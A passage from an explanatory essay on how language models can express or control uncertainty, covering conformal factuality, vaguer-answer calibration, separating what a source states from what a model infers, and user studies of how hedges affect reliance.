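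### Removing claims to obtain a guarantee

A hedge tells the reader about one answer but sets no limit on how many errors get through. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do set a limit, by deleting doubtful claims. Their method, conformal factuality, has five steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims.
2. It answers the question five more times. Each claim's score is the number of these answers that contain it, and GPT-4's own stated confidence breaks ties.
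3. For a set of held-out questions, people label every claim as right or wrong. For each answer, a program finds the lowest safe cut-off, above which every remaining claim is right.
4. The program sorts these *n* cut-offs from low to high and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the error rate the developer will accept.
5. For a new question, the program deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off and joins up the rest.

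Suppose there are nine held-out answers and *α* is 20%. The program chooses the eighth-lowest of their cut-offs. The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among the other nine. In eight of those positions it is no higher than the one the program chose, so the shortened answer is entirely correct with a probability of at least 80%.

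The guarantee holds no matter how poor the scores are, but the program deletes more claims when they are poor. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three sets. For biographies, the share of entirely correct answers rose from about 30% to 80%, but the program deleted about half the claims. The share rose by about 15 percentage points for both Natural Questions, where the program deleted about a quarter of the claims, and maths problems, where it deleted about a tenth. The shortened biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy still describes his career at *The Globe and Mail*, but omits when and where he was born.

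The method penalizes inference because a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong. Suppose an answer concludes that each of ten Flemish students speaks both Dutch and French, and each conclusion is 96% likely to be true. If the conclusions are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 66%. To be 80% sure of an error-free answer, the program could keep at most five, even though the other five are also each 96% likely to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto describe a version that guarantees only that a chosen share of the claims is right, but they found that it gained little.

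The labels add to the problem because Mohri and Hashimoto counted a claim as wrong if they couldn't verify it. "Johnny is their son" would therefore count as an error even if it were true, and a few such cases among the held-out answers would raise the cut-off for all answers.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) points out that this gives no assurance about any particular question, so a system could be reliable on famous people and poor on obscure ones. The paper's alternative is to sample answers to one question until a checker can establish that errors are rarer than a set limit. If the checker can't establish this, the system abstains. With a limit of 5%, the system would withhold all 100 answers in the 60% example.

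### Saying something less specific

The mathematics works for any series of progressively weaker answers, as long as the last one claims nothing, so claims don't have to be deleted. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) makes them vaguer instead.

The system asks a model the same question 100 times and groups the answers by meaning. When asked for the largest US city, the model might answer Los Angeles most often, but sometimes New York or Chicago. The system starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones to form larger sets. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside. For Los Angeles and New York, the claim is that the largest city is coastal. The system then uses held-out questions to determine how large the set must be to reach a chosen level of accuracy.

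In another example, the question is where the singer Pepi Litman was born. The model's first answer, Kyiv, is wrong. Its second answer, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", is also wrong. Its third answer drops "central or eastern" and is right.

The researchers compared the method with abstention, using Llama 3 8B. On SimpleQA, where the model is rarely confident, giving vaguer answers raised accuracy much more than abstaining on the least certain questions did. When its answers were vague enough, the small model scored higher than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% right. But the scoring accepted any relevant answer consistent with the correct one, so "a coastal city" received the same credit as "New York". Jiang and colleagues measured how much information the answers contained and found that it fell steadily as accuracy rose.

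A vaguer answer can be more useful than no answer. Naming only the country Pepi Litman came from is enough for a reader who wants to know the country. For Johnny, the method might produce "a child whom Greg and Betsy look after", which is nearly certain but doesn't say whether he is their son, which most readers want to know. A hedge such as "probably their son" addresses that question, and it also works well with the vaguer answer, as in "a child they look after, probably their son".

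### Separating what the source states from what the model infers

A single hedge also doesn't tell the reader where a claim comes from. An answer can show this by keeping three kinds of content apart:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| What the source states | Greg has to stay after hours, and Betsy can't collect Johnny. |
| What the model infers, and why | Johnny is probably their son, because they share the kindergarten days and Greg calls Betsy "honey". |
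| What the model doesn't know | Johnny's age |

Giving the reason for an inference lets a reader find fault with it. Someone who knows that Greg and Betsy run a childminding service will see that the shared kindergarten days prove little. If the model had written only "probably", the same reader might assume that it had better evidence.

The separation would also help with the checking problems described earlier. A checker could hold the first part to strict entailment and the second to whatever probability the setting requires. A model could then include a sound inference without lowering its score.

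Yona and colleagues similarly argue that one confidence number isn't enough. A model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks a fact, and the reader needs to know which. A reader told "It depends on what you meant" can ask a clearer question, and one told "I don't recall" can look the answer up. They list this as an unsolved problem because a model would first have to identify the source of its uncertainty.

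Labels can also be wrong. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, models often cited a real paper for something it didn't contain, which amounts to labeling an invented claim as "what the source states". A checker can catch that by comparing the claim with the source. It is harder to catch a reason that sounds plausible but played no part in producing the conclusion, though the reader can still judge whether the reason supports the conclusion.

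### How readers use hedges

Users may prefer decisive answers, and training on their ratings may have made models sound sure. Yona and colleagues reply that a model needn't hedge in creative work, and that in a long text it can flag only the doubtful date or line of code.

The available ratings don't settle whether they are right. In *MetaFaith*, people preferred the improved answers to those from a simpler request for uncertainty in 83% of comparisons. In the 2026 study by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, people preferred the new method's hedges to those of Eikema and colleagues about 96% of the time, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. The older method repeated the same few phrases, especially in long answers. Both results show that people prefer well-written hedges to clumsy ones, but not whether they prefer hedged answers to unhedged ones.

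How marking uncertainty affects readers' behavior matters more than whether readers like it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva cite a 2024 user study by Kim, Liao and others, which suggests that hedges in ordinary language can reduce people's overreliance on a model when they are looking for information. A later experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), reports more mixed results. It showed people uncertainty at one of three levels (single tokens, relations within the answer, or the whole answer) and recorded how they made decisions.

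Uncertainty marks on single tokens made people agree with the model more often but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. This counts against flagging only the doubtful detail, such as a date, although a mark on a token isn't the same as a hedge in a sentence. Marks on relations and on the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marks on relations also led people to click fewer links, do fewer web searches, and report relying more on the model and its uncertainty information.

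The last result matters for the 100 answers at 60% confidence, where hedging did better at high stakes because the reader checked the doubtful answers. If the marks make people feel that someone has already checked the answers, much of that advantage disappears, however accurate the marks are.
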